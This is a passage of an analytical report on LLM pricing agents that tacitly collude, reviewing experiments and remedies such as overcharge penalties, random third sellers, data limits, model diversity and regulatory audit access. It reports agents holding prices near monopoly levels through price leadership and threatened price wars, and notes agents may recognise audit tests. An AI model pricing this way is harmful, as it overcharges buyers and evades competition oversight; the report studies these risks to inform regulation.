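Here $\pi_{i,t}$ is the seller's gross profit, $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection and $X_{i,t}$ is the seller's accumulated overcharge. The software deducts the expected penalty every round instead of drawing a large fine at random, which makes the results less noisy. The two terms are

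$$\phi_t = \min\{1,\; 0.02 + 0.8\max(0, \bar z_t - 0.2) + 0.5\max(0, z_t - z_{t-1})\}$$

$$X_{i,t} = 0.9\,X_{i,t-1} + 0.15\,\max(0, p_{i,t} - 1.473)\,q_{i,t}$$

where $z_t$ is the price index in that round and $\bar z_t$ is its average over the last 25 rounds. The detection probability therefore depends on both the level of prices and any recent increase. It is zero until 25 rounds have passed.

Suppose both sellers have charged 1.73 for a long time. Each sells 42.7 units per round and earns a gross profit of 31.20. The price index is 0.57, so the detection probability is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.315. This round's overcharge is 0.257 × 42.7, or about 11.0. Adding 15 per cent of that (1.65) to the 14.83 carried over from earlier rounds gives an accumulated overcharge of 16.48. The penalty is 5.19, so the profit reported to the agent is 26.01.

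The same calculation for other steady prices gives the following results.

| Price charged by both sellers | Gross profit | Detection probability | Accumulated overcharge | Penalty | Observed profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 22.30 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 | 22.30 |
| 1.65 | 28.93 | 0.173 | 11.8 | 2.05 | 26.88 |
| 1.73 | 31.20 | 0.315 | 16.5 | 5.19 | 26.01 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 0.660 | 24.7 | 16.33 | 17.42 |

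The penalty makes the monopoly price less profitable than competition, but competition is still not the most profitable outcome for the sellers. Two perfectly coordinated sellers would earn the most at a price of about 1.65, which is a price index of 0.39.

The rule's memory also creates a problem for agents that learn from their profits. If both sellers went from 1.73 to the Nash price in one round, they would still pay about 4.40 for past overcharges, and their observed profit would fall from 26.01 to about 17.90. Profit would recover over the following rounds, but an agent might abandon the lower price before then. The rule may therefore be better at stopping prices from rising than at lowering prices that are already high. Garra applied the rule from the start of each run, so his experiment does not test whether it lowers prices that are already high.

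### Results with DeepSeek-V3.1

Garra tested the penalty and a third seller separately, with seven runs for each prompt. The agents were not told about the penalty rule and saw only their reduced profits.

| Condition | P1 average price | P1 price index | P1 runs above Nash | P2 average price | P2 price index | P2 runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.730 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.17 | 2 of 7 |
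| Overcharge penalty | 1.508 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.09 | 2 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller changes the Nash and monopoly prices, so the last row uses recalculated benchmarks.

Under P1, the penalty brought the average price close to the Nash level. The written warning had a smaller effect, leaving the index at 0.24. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that they had inferred the existence of a regulator. Unlike a warning, which an agent has to understand, a penalty can therefore affect an agent that doesn't know about it.

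Some runs probably had much higher prices than the average. Penalties averaged 4.74 per cent of gross profit in the last 50 rounds under P1. Two sellers that steadily charged 1.508 would have lost only about 0.2 per cent, while two that steadily charged 1.73 would have lost about 17 per cent. The simplest explanation is that one or two of the seven runs stayed well above the Nash price and others ended below it, although large price swings would also have raised the penalties.

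The agents also continued to respond to each other's prices. Under P1, the estimated response to the other agent's previous price was 0.43 with the penalty and 0.17 without it, and the plans most typical of P1 referred to stable coordination at around \$1.47. A monitor that searched the agents' text for coordination could have flagged them even though they charged the competitive price.

Garra tested one model with seven runs per prompt and presents the results as exploratory. His significance tests compare P1 with P2 under each condition, but they don't compare the penalty with no intervention. He chose the rule's constants to make the penalty noticeable but not catastrophic, and other values might work better or worse.

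Garra did not test a fixed fine, so the experiment does not show that damages work better than fixed fines. His detection probability rises with the price level, so a fixed fine would also have discouraged high prices. For example, the expected cost of a fine of 20 would have been 0.40 per round at the Nash price and 6.30 at a price of 1.73.

A court or competition authority could impose such a penalty, but it would need to know the competitive price, each seller's sales and, for Garra's version, the monopoly price. Lawmakers would also have to extend damages to tacit collusion. As with a contested fine, the agent would not see the penalty in time unless the company estimated its liability each day and subtracted it from the agent's profit figures. The company would have a reason to do so only if it expected to pay.

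### A third seller with random prices

In the other experiment, Garra added a third, non-LLM seller that drew its price at random each round from between 1.43 and 1.52, a range centred on the Nash price for two sellers. With this seller in the market, the Nash price for the two LLM agents falls from 1.473 to 1.389, and the price that maximises their joint profit falls from 1.925 to 1.563.

Every run ended below the new Nash price under both prompts. Ordinary competition would produce much of the fall under P1. If the agents had kept their old price index of 0.57 on the new scale, their price would have fallen from 1.73 to about 1.49, which is about 0.24 of the total fall of 0.41. The rest came from a lower index, so the third seller seems to have disrupted coordination too.

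The agents' behaviour supports this interpretation. Under P1, the agents' response to the other LLM agent's previous price fell from 0.17 to 0.02. Their plans mentioned price wars about 11 times per run, compared with about 48 times under the penalty. The third seller's prices did not depend on what anyone else did, so the agents could not influence them with threats or rewards.

Garra warns that prices below the Nash level may reflect excessive competitive pressure. They may also reflect weak feedback. If the other agent charges 1.325 and the third seller charges its average price, an agent that also charges 1.325 earns about 12.4 per round. Raising its price to about 1.38, its best response, would increase its profit by only 1.5 per cent. The random variation in the third seller's prices could easily hide a difference that small.

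An authority cannot simply order a new competitor to enter a market. A public body or a marketplace with its own brand could act as the third seller, but it would need real products and an estimate of the competitive price. In the simulation, this seller would earn about 10 per round at the agents' average P1 price, before any fixed costs. But a commercial entrant would probably not keep pricing at random. If it also used an LLM agent, prices might even rise, as they did when Keppo and colleagues increased the number of patient LLM sellers from two to three.

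### Showing cheaper sellers to more customers

A marketplace can reward a price cut by showing the seller to more customers. Keppo and colleagues call this price-directed prominence and attribute it to Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023). They list it among several platform rules aimed at Q-learning programs, along with rankings that are the same for every customer. Through trial and error, these programs can learn that a lower price brings more customers without any information about the visibility rule.

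An extreme version of the rule in the standard market would show customers only the cheapest seller, chosen at random if prices were equal. Two sellers that both charged 1.80 would earn 27.6 each. If one cut its price to 1.79, it would be the only one shown and would earn about 55.2. If its rival then punished it by pricing at cost for one round, it would lose 27.6, the same amount it had gained. One round of punishment would therefore deter the cut only if the seller valued the next round's profit as much as the current round's. Without the rule, valuing the next round's profit at about 65 per cent of the current round's is enough. A longer punishment would still deter a patient seller, so the rule makes collusion harder but doesn't rule it out.

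Hiding a seller also hurts customers who would have preferred its product. Under the demand formula, buyers who see only one seller are better off than buyers who see two sellers charging 1.73 only if that one seller charges less than about 1.56. A milder rule that lists the cheaper seller first but still shows the other would preserve more choice but reward price cuts less.

An experiment by Bichler and colleagues suggests that results for older algorithms may not carry over to LLM agents. In one of their markets, the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, much as it would if a marketplace displayed only the lowest price. Of the 28 possible pairings of seven conventional learning algorithms, which did not include Q-learning, 25 were at competitive prices after ten million rounds. But when two LLM agents competed in this market, buyers received only 15 per cent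 of the gains from trade if the agents saw each other's past prices, compared with 95 per cent if they saw only summaries of their own results.

Bichler and colleagues' experiment shows that giving all the customers to the cheapest seller does not by itself make LLM agents compete. However, they did not design the market to test a platform rule. A visibility rule that also took past price cuts into account might work better. A marketplace could introduce a visibility rule using only sellers' posted prices and its control over its own search results, without knowing sellers' costs or the demand formula.

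### Limiting what agents see

Bichler and colleagues also varied the information given to LLM agents in the standard market, with five runs for each version. When agents saw a full record of both sellers' prices, they charged around the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices or replacing the full record with a summary each roughly halved the price index, and doing both lowered it further. Shortening the record to five rounds did not lower prices, so the content of the record mattered more than its length.

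Results varied widely between runs, and the benefit may disappear when sellers use different systems. In the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw full price records with one that received summaries. Cost was 0.10, and the highest price buyers would pay was 0.36. When both agents could see each other's prices, the lower of the two prices averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the average was 0.26, still far above the competitive range, which ends at about 0.126.

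The second agent could benefit from its rival's price without seeing it. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could also charge a high price if it stayed slightly cheaper. The second agent earned 71 per cent of the profit. Each version was run only once, so the exact figures may not be typical.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed, averaged or summarised data. A marketplace controls its own data feed and could do this without knowing costs or demand. But customers have to see current prices, and a seller's software could collect them from the public pages. A stricter rule would forbid the seller from giving those prices to its agent, but to enforce it, an authority would have to inspect the agent's inputs. Private data is easier to restrict. Keppo and colleagues note that in its case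 against RealPage, the US Justice Department targeted information-sharing as a way for competitors to coordinate.

### Limiting how often prices change

The evidence on less frequent price changes is weaker. In the standard market, Bichler and colleagues measured a price index of only 0.13 for agents that reconsidered their strategy every 50 rounds. But these agents also received summaries, could not see their rival's prices, and chose a probability for each price instead of a single price. The software drew a price from those probabilities every round, so the price could still change often. The low index therefore does not show what a limit on price changes would do.

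A simple calculation suggests that such a limit would have to be severe. If both sellers could change their prices only once a week, a seller that cut its price would earn extra profit for a week, but the punishment would also last a week. The threat of punishment deters a cut only if sellers value the next period's profit at 65 per cent or more of the current period's. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, they would value it at less than that only if prices stayed fixed for about four and a half years.

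A rule that delayed only the rival's response might do more. If a rival had to wait two rounds before it could match a price cut, the seller that made the cut would gain about 15, and one round of punishment would take back 11.45. The rival could make up for the delay by punishing for longer, but whether LLM agents would do so needs to be tested. A marketplace could enforce either rule using its own log of price changes. However, a shop would also have to wait to adjust its prices when its costs changed, even if lower costs would have let it charge less.

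## Do more sellers and a mix of models break up collusion?

Most experiments on LLM pricing agents pair an agent with a copy of itself. Real markets may have more than two competitors, and those competitors may use different models, instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues argue that these differences make collusion fragile. If so, ordinary variety among companies would partly protect buyers without any new rule.

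### How patient the sellers must be

Keppo and colleagues start from a standard model of repeated competition. Two sellers charge a high price until one of them cuts it, after which both charge the Nash price forever. Each seller values profit in the next round at a fraction $\delta$ of the same profit now, so a patient seller has a $\delta$ close to 1. Let $\pi^C$ be a seller's profit per round at the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the round when it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ its Nash profit. It keeps the high price only if

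$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta} \ge \pi^D + \frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}$$

The left side is the value of charging the high price in every round, and the right side is the value of one very profitable round followed by Nash profits. Multiplying by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives the patience threshold:

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}$$

At the monopoly price in the standard market, $\pi^C$ is 33.75, $\pi^D$ is 41.2 and $\pi^N$ is 22.30, so the threshold is 0.39. A lower target price is easier to sustain, with a threshold of 0.26 at a price of 1.80.

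Both sellers must reach the threshold. A seller that cares only about the current round has a $\delta$ of 0 and gains by undercutting any price above the Nash level, so the prospect of a price war cannot deter it.

Poor information weakens the arrangement in another way, because a seller that cannot see its rival's prices may not notice a cut. If it notices with probability $m$, the condition for its rival becomes

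$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^C+m(\pi^C-\pi^N)}$$

At the monopoly price, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.56 if one seller notices half of its rival's price cuts, and to 0.87 if it notices one in ten. The better-informed seller is the one tempted to cut its price, because its rival might not notice.

### Experiments with unlike pairs

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the standard market with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave patient agents a $\delta$ of 0.95 and impatient agents a $\delta$ of 0. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

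| Sellers | Price | Rise over the Nash price |
|---|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | 1.472 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.619 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.583 | 8% |
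| Patient 32B agent and patient 14B agent | 1.775 | 21% |

The two Q-learning rows show the lower of the two prices in round 1,000 because those pairs never met the stopping rule. The other rows show average prices.

Differences in patience and data both lowered prices, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts that one impatient seller should remove the whole price increase, and nearly half of it remained. Price leadership could explain most of the remainder without any threat of punishment. A rival that maximises its immediate profit will partly match a price rise, so a patient seller can gain by raising its price first. In the standard market, the leader earns most by charging about 1.64, and its rival's most profitable reply is about 1.54. These prices average 8 per cent above the Nash price.

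The result for unequal data is also hard to explain by incentives alone. With a $\delta$ of 0.95, sellers could sustain the monopoly price even if one of them noticed only about one price cut in 30. The agent without price data could have noticed every cut, because demand was constant and an unexplained fall in its sales could only mean that its rival had cut its price, but it does not seem to have made that inference. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, it stayed at 1.60 while the other agent tried 1.65, got no response, and settled at 1.55.

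A more capable model might work out what its rival is doing. With GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues found that an impatient partner lowered the price from 2.312 to 1.999 and unequal data lowered it to 2.087, both still above the monopoly price. The evidence is limited, with five runs per condition, but it suggests that collusion is more fragile with some models than with others.

### When the other seller is not a language model

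Keppo and colleagues conclude that pairing an LLM agent with a Q-learning program disrupts coordination entirely. In one run, the agent tried to hold its price at 1.59 and then followed the program down to 1.51. But the stopping rule measures only how close the two prices are, so a program whose price keeps jumping would fail it whether prices were high or low. With the program that continued to learn, the lower price was still 8 per cent above the Nash level, about as high as the average price of the pair with unequal data.

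Bichler and colleagues provide a counterexample from their market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired an LLM agent with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without sales. From round 3, the agent charged the same price as the program, so both kept selling and the program kept raising its price. In round 21, both reached the highest price buyers would pay.

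A different program, which used a learning method called coin betting, had the opposite effect. It stayed just below the LLM agent's price and earned 71 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit over 300 rounds. The LLM agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. Each of these results comes from a single run, but they suggest that an unfamiliar rival disrupts high prices only if it undercuts them, and that a rival that follows price rises can make collusion easier.

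### A larger and a smaller model

Pairing models of different sizes barely lowered the price, although a 32B agent and a 14B agent took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for two 32B agents. Keppo and colleagues attribute the high price to leadership. In the run they describe, the larger model held a fairly steady price averaging 1.82 for the first 344 rounds and often wrote about avoiding price wars. The smaller model experimented more and gradually learned to price close to the larger one.

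The larger model also came to benefit from the arrangement. It eventually charged about 1.75 while the smaller one stayed near 1.80, which would give them profits of about 34.3 and 30.0 per round, respectively. Both models come from the same family, so this experiment is weak evidence of what happens when sellers use models from different developers.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report prices 36, 11 and 3 per cent above 1.473, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers join the market, so these figures understate the price rises, and the 3 per cent figure is not good evidence that collusion almost disappears with five sellers. The demand formula gives the correct benchmark for each market.

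| Sellers | Patience threshold at the monopoly price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Published rise | Rise over the correct Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.801 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.000 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.632 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.514 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

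Three agents charged exactly the monopoly price. Four agents charged less than two agents did, but still 23 per cent more than the competitive level. The figure for five sellers is again the lowest price in round 1,000, so the average was probably higher. Buyers would benefit from a fourth and fifth seller, but five did not bring the price down to the competitive level.

The patience threshold rises with the number of sellers because undercutting takes customers from more rivals. It stays far below the agents' patience of 0.95, so even five sellers had enough reason to hold the monopoly price, but they seem to have had trouble settling on a common price. Three agents took an average of 208 rounds to settle and four took 542, while five had not settled by round 1,000. In their written reasoning, the five agents repeatedly expressed concern about being undercut.

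In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, the number of sellers mattered less than the software around the model. Four agents that saw full price records all charged the maximum price of 0.36 from round 74 on. In markets that mixed such agents with others that received summaries and output probabilities, three sellers were enough to lower the price to between 0.112 and 0.118, close to the cost of 0.10.

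### Models from different developers

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested the cheapest model from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. Every market had four sellers, which all used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different model. Each of the 11 combinations had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The prompt was a shortened version of P1, and the agents could not communicate.

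| Model used by all four sellers | Average price | Price index | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

Claude and Gemini sustained high profits on their own, whereas the GPT agents' very high prices never settled.

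Opening prices explain much of the later pricing. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Prices fell quickly for about 30 rounds, but then the Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped changing them, so markets that started high tended to stay high.

The study judges mixed markets by comparing their profits with the average for the same models in single-model markets. The table adds the same comparison for prices, which gives different results.

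| Models in the market | Profit index, mixed | Profit index, single-model average | Price, mixed | Price, single-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
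| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Mixing models has no consistent effect on profits. Judged by profit, the three pairs that include Gemini look more collusive than their single-model markets and the other three look less collusive, but these differences could be due to chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. Only the market with all four models had reliably lower profits.

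Prices in every mixed market were at least slightly lower than the average of its single-model markets. The two measures give different results because some single-model markets set prices well above the level that would have earned the sellers the most profit. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, for example, prices froze at 3.00. Adding a model with a lower opening price brought the market back towards the monopoly price, which increased profits and slightly lowered what buyers paid. The study did not test the price differences for significance, and the difference for Gemini and Claude is negligible.

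The effect of mixing models depends on which model a seller gives up and which one it adopts, so an average of single-model markets is also the wrong baseline for many real decisions. If two of four DeepSeek sellers switched to Gemini, the average price would rise from 1.51 to 1.82. If two of four GPT sellers switched to DeepSeek, it would fall from 2.62 to 1.55.

### Who earns the extra profit?

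The model that kept prices high earned less than a rival that charged slightly less. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. In the market with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

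*Who Leads and Who Collects* compares this to the theory of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price high and its followers sell more by charging slightly less. The leaders rarely retaliated. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude agent did so only 18 per cent of the time. These high prices therefore depended more on agents not changing their prices than on punishment.

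The pattern makes it hard to assign liability. Fining the seller whose agent led prices upwards would punish the one that gained little, but the seller that gained most could be a follower that never raised its price. Damages based on each seller's own overcharge would apply to both sellers.

### Sellers that share one model

Models from different developers can still collude, but sharing a model creates a separate risk. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers that ask the same LLM whether to set a high or a low price and always follow its advice. The LLM's propensity is how strongly it leans towards high prices, and its output fidelity is how reliably its recommendations reflect that leaning. High fidelity makes the two sellers more likely to receive the same recommendation.

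In one version of their market, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. A seller choosing independently would always pick the low price because it earns more whatever its rival does.

When two sellers take advice from the same model, high prices can earn more than low ones if the sellers receive the same recommendation often enough. Suppose the model recommends high and low prices equally often, and the sellers' recommendations match 90 per cent of the time. High recommendations then earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85 on average, and low ones earn 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.15. If the recommendations match only 60 per cent of the time, high ones earn 2.40 and low ones 2.60.

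The developer periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results, which moves its propensity towards whichever recommendation earned more. Cao and Hu prove that below a critical level of fidelity, prices always end up competitive. Above it, they can end up either competitive or high, depending on the model's initial propensity. With perfect fidelity, the model eventually always recommends the high price unless its initial propensity to do so was zero. Companies have ordinary reasons to want high fidelity, since consistent prices are easier to explain to customers and managers.

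Neither seller in this model watches or punishes the other, so the high prices would not count as collusion under Tran and Yu's definition. A revised version is titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, which does not contain the word "collusion".

*Who Leads and Who Collects* provides some evidence for the shared leaning. All 220 Gemini agents opened at the same price, as did all 220 Claude agents. But the agreement may need to be strong. In the example, high recommendations earn more only if the sellers receive the same advice more than two-thirds of the time, a correlation above 0.33. Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.053 between bidding agents sharing a model.

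The retraining step is more speculative. Cao and Hu cite settings that let Google, Anthropic and xAI train on users' interactions, but these do not show that any developer rewards its model for the profits of competing shops. Without that feedback, a shared model could still give similar advice, but its propensity would not rise the way the theory describes.

### Would rules on model diversity help?

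An authority could discourage competing sellers from all using the same model, for example by limiting one supplier's share of a market or by considering pricing software when it reviews mergers. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) gives this some theoretical support. In its formal model, consumers are worse off when companies' pricing algorithms are more closely correlated.

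Keppo and colleagues also read the study of German petrol stations as a sign that collusion may require similar software. But that study looked at whether all local stations used pricing software, not whether they used the same kind.

A rule based on the number of developers could easily fail to prevent collusion. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers would satisfy it and still earn 92 per cent of the possible extra profit. The rule could also raise prices by moving sellers away from a model that prices competitively, as in the switch from DeepSeek to Gemini. Models with different names may also behave alike because, as Cao and Hu note, developers train smaller models to imitate leading ones and use much of the same training text.

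The instructions that companies give their agents may matter more than which developer built the model. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should ask whether it would give previously different pricing systems the same objective. A merged company could raise prices without changing any model if it gave a long-term goal to a subsidiary's agent that had focused on short-term profit. An authority could check for this by simulating the market under the old and new objectives, which would be more informative than a list of model suppliers.

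### When would limits on data sharing help?

Limits on sharing rivals' private data have a firmer basis. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with unequal data as support for the US Justice Department's action against RealPage over such sharing. But only one agent in that experiment lost access to its rival's price history, while a rule that applied to everyone would remove both agents' access. Bichler and colleagues ran the closest test of such a rule, and their agents charged less when neither could see the other's prices.

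The unequal-data result also implies that giving a poorly informed seller better data can raise prices. Keppo and colleagues note that data companies sell detailed competitor prices to premium customers and only broad averages to others. In their DeepSeek experiment, equal access raised the average price from 1.576 to 1.801, so a rule requiring it could have the same effect, even though it might seem fair to small shops.

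Restricting customer data carries a different risk. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Bimpikis and colleagues showing that customers can be worse off when competing companies lose data they use to tailor prices. Some records can help companies both coordinate prices and tailor them. Rental transactions, for instance, reveal what other landlords charge and what tenants will pay, so a ban meant to prevent coordination could also weaken competition for individual tenants.

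Cao and Hu's theory suggests a narrower restriction that would stop an AI developer from training a pricing model on the combined results of competing sellers. This would break the feedback loop without limiting which model a shop can choose. Requiring more frequent retraining would be less reliable. In their theory, small batches of data add random variation that can push a model out of a collusive pattern, but the same variation could presumably push a competitive model into one.

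Existing rules on shared software do not clearly cover sellers that independently choose the same LLM. According to Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, California's amended antitrust law condemns distributing a common pricing algorithm if the distributor coerces someone into adopting a recommended price. Two shops that each choose the same LLM because it is cheap and convenient have not been coerced, even if its advice leads both to charge more.

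## How could regulators get the access that audits need?

Each audit needs a particular kind of access, and different companies may hold the parts.

| Access | Audits it permits | Who holds it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public prices | Screening for prices that are high, unusually stable or move together | Anyone can collect them; a marketplace has the full history | Outsiders don't know costs or demand, so competition can look like collusion |
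| Sales and cost records | Calibrated-regret audits | The seller; a marketplace or pricing vendor has some of them | Few agents record the probability of each price, and sellers may overstate costs |
| Ability to query the agent | Forced price cuts and certification tests | The seller or its pricing vendor | The agent may recognise a test, or the developer may have withdrawn the model |
| Prompts, memory and logs | Screening of written reasoning, reruns of past decisions, checks on what data the agent used | The seller or its vendor; the model developer may hold temporary copies | Nobody may have saved them |
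| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | Examining or steering activations | The model developer, or anyone who downloads an open model | Commercial secrecy; the developer may be abroad and suspected of nothing |

A shop might rent its agent from a software vendor, which sends every prompt to a model run by a third company, the developer. The shop knows its costs, the vendor has the prompt and perhaps the agent's notes, and the developer has the weights. To test the agent with a forced price cut, an authority needs the vendor's software, a copy of the current notes and a model that still runs, but not the weights. An authority that wants to know how the agent behaves therefore benefits most from being able to query it and having access to its notes.

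### What authorities can already demand

Competition authorities have broad powers to collect evidence once they open an investigation. In the UK, the Competition Act 1998 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) demand documents and information and search business premises. Regulation 1/2003 gives the European Commission similar powers, and its inspectors can examine business records in any medium. In the US, the Antitrust Civil Process Act lets the Justice Department demand documents, written answers and testimony before it files a civil case. Saved prompts and logs are business records, so these powers should cover them.

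Regulators can obtain only records that someone has kept. In the main GPT-4 experiment, each agent replaced its notes every round. If a seller's software kept only the latest version, a regulator's order that arrived after round 300 would produce only the last set of notes. A company's duty to preserve evidence usually begins only when it knows about an investigation or expects one. Some model developers also show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, so sellers using those models never have the full text.

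Powers to require tests are less common. An authority can ask a company to explain its software and compile figures, but it is less clear that it can make a retailer run its agent through hundreds of simulated rounds. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 explicitly lets the CMA require a company to perform a specified test if the CMA has designated it as having "strategic market status", meaning lasting power in a digital activity. This could help with auditing a large marketplace that supplies agents to its sellers, but it would not cover an ordinary shop.

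UK regulators are considering how such powers apply to agentic AI, systems that plan and act towards a goal. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they are assessing the digital markets powers alongside the Competition Act and market investigations. A March 2026 paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of UK regulators, lists price-fixing among the behaviours of AI agents in simulations, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026).

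The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a blog post from the same month, adds that the authority is screening markets for algorithmic collusion and has built the expertise to investigate pricing systems. The CMA also offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and companies that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm can now apply for leniency. Both offers depend on somebody knowing about the collusion. If two agents collude tacitly, people at both companies may be unaware of it, and even if an employee notices, the collusion may not be an illegal cartel that they can report.

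The CMA advises companies that use LLMs for pricing to consider stress-testing their prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion. The stress tests are the more useful advice, because the same instruction against collusion brought GPT-5.4 to the Nash price but made a small DeepSeek model charge more. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a separate CMA paper, recommends strong audit logs, but does so in an example about an agent that shops for a consumer. It also rejects "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" of AI. The CMA thus encourages UK sellers to test their agents, but neither document requires them to keep the records that an auditor would need.

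### Access under the RealPage settlement

The US Justice Department has negotiated much more detailed access in a case about older pricing software. In 2024, it sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential data, such as signed leases and occupancy figures, and to align their rents. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement terms. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

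The settlement sets different rules for running the software and for training its models. To recommend a rent, the software may generally use only public data and the landlord's own confidential data. To train its models, RealPage may use some confidential data from other landlords if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. Its existing models cannot use a geographic variable narrower than a state, and new models trained on such data cannot use one narrower than the country. These limits make it harder for a model to learn what a landlord's local competitors are doing.

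Some of the settlement's terms concern how the software behaves. The department had alleged that RealPage's software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' data, but could go above the corresponding ceiling. The settlement requires the software to have the same flexibility in both directions, with limits that each landlord sets. It also bars RealPage from rewarding landlords for accepting its recommendations. It could be useful to check whether an LLM agent's software similarly blocks large price cuts but allows large increases.

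The Department of Justice can inspect the code and "pseudocode" of RealPage's software, interview employees and obtain documents that explain how the software is trained, how it determines prices and how these processes have changed. A monitor chosen by the department and paid by RealPage will report every year for three years, and possibly for another 18 months. RealPage's general counsel must also certify compliance every year.

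These terms would fit an LLM agent fairly well. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord in the same case, defines pseudocode as a description of a program's steps "in plain or natural language". A prompt that tells an agent how to choose a price arguably meets this definition. The agent's notes and its reasoning about a particular rent probably do not, though the government could obtain them as ordinary records if the company had saved them. The impact statement describes rights to inspect records but no duty to log each recommendation.

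The Willow Bridge judgment also imposes duties on a user of pricing software. Willow Bridge must notify the department 30 days before it uses another company's rent-setting product. It must also obtain the vendor's certification that the product complies with the limits on confidential data, except for RealPage's products once the court has approved RealPage's settlement. The judgment's definition of such products covers any software or service that generates or recommends rents, so an LLM pricing agent would qualify. But a vendor that builds on another developer's model may not know whether the training text included confidential rental data. The vendor would need an assurance from the developer, which is not a party to the judgment.

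Willow Bridge must also appoint a compliance officer to audit the staff who set rents and at least 12 randomly selected employees who manage properties every year. Greystar, another landlord, must send the government a description of its pricing system every year for five years, according to Courthouse News. The government can therefore follow changes to the software through both the vendor and the users.

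An authority could not impose all this on a shop just because its agent charged high prices. The companies accepted these terms to end a lawsuit about data sharing, and the department needed a case before it could bargain for access.

### Shared data or independent agents?

In the standard market, LLM agents have held supracompetitive prices using only each other's posted prices. The Willow Bridge judgment treats advertised rents as public, and a data company charging a subscription for them does not by itself make them nonpublic. The limits in these settlements would therefore allow pricing agents to see each other's posted prices, as they did in the standard market.

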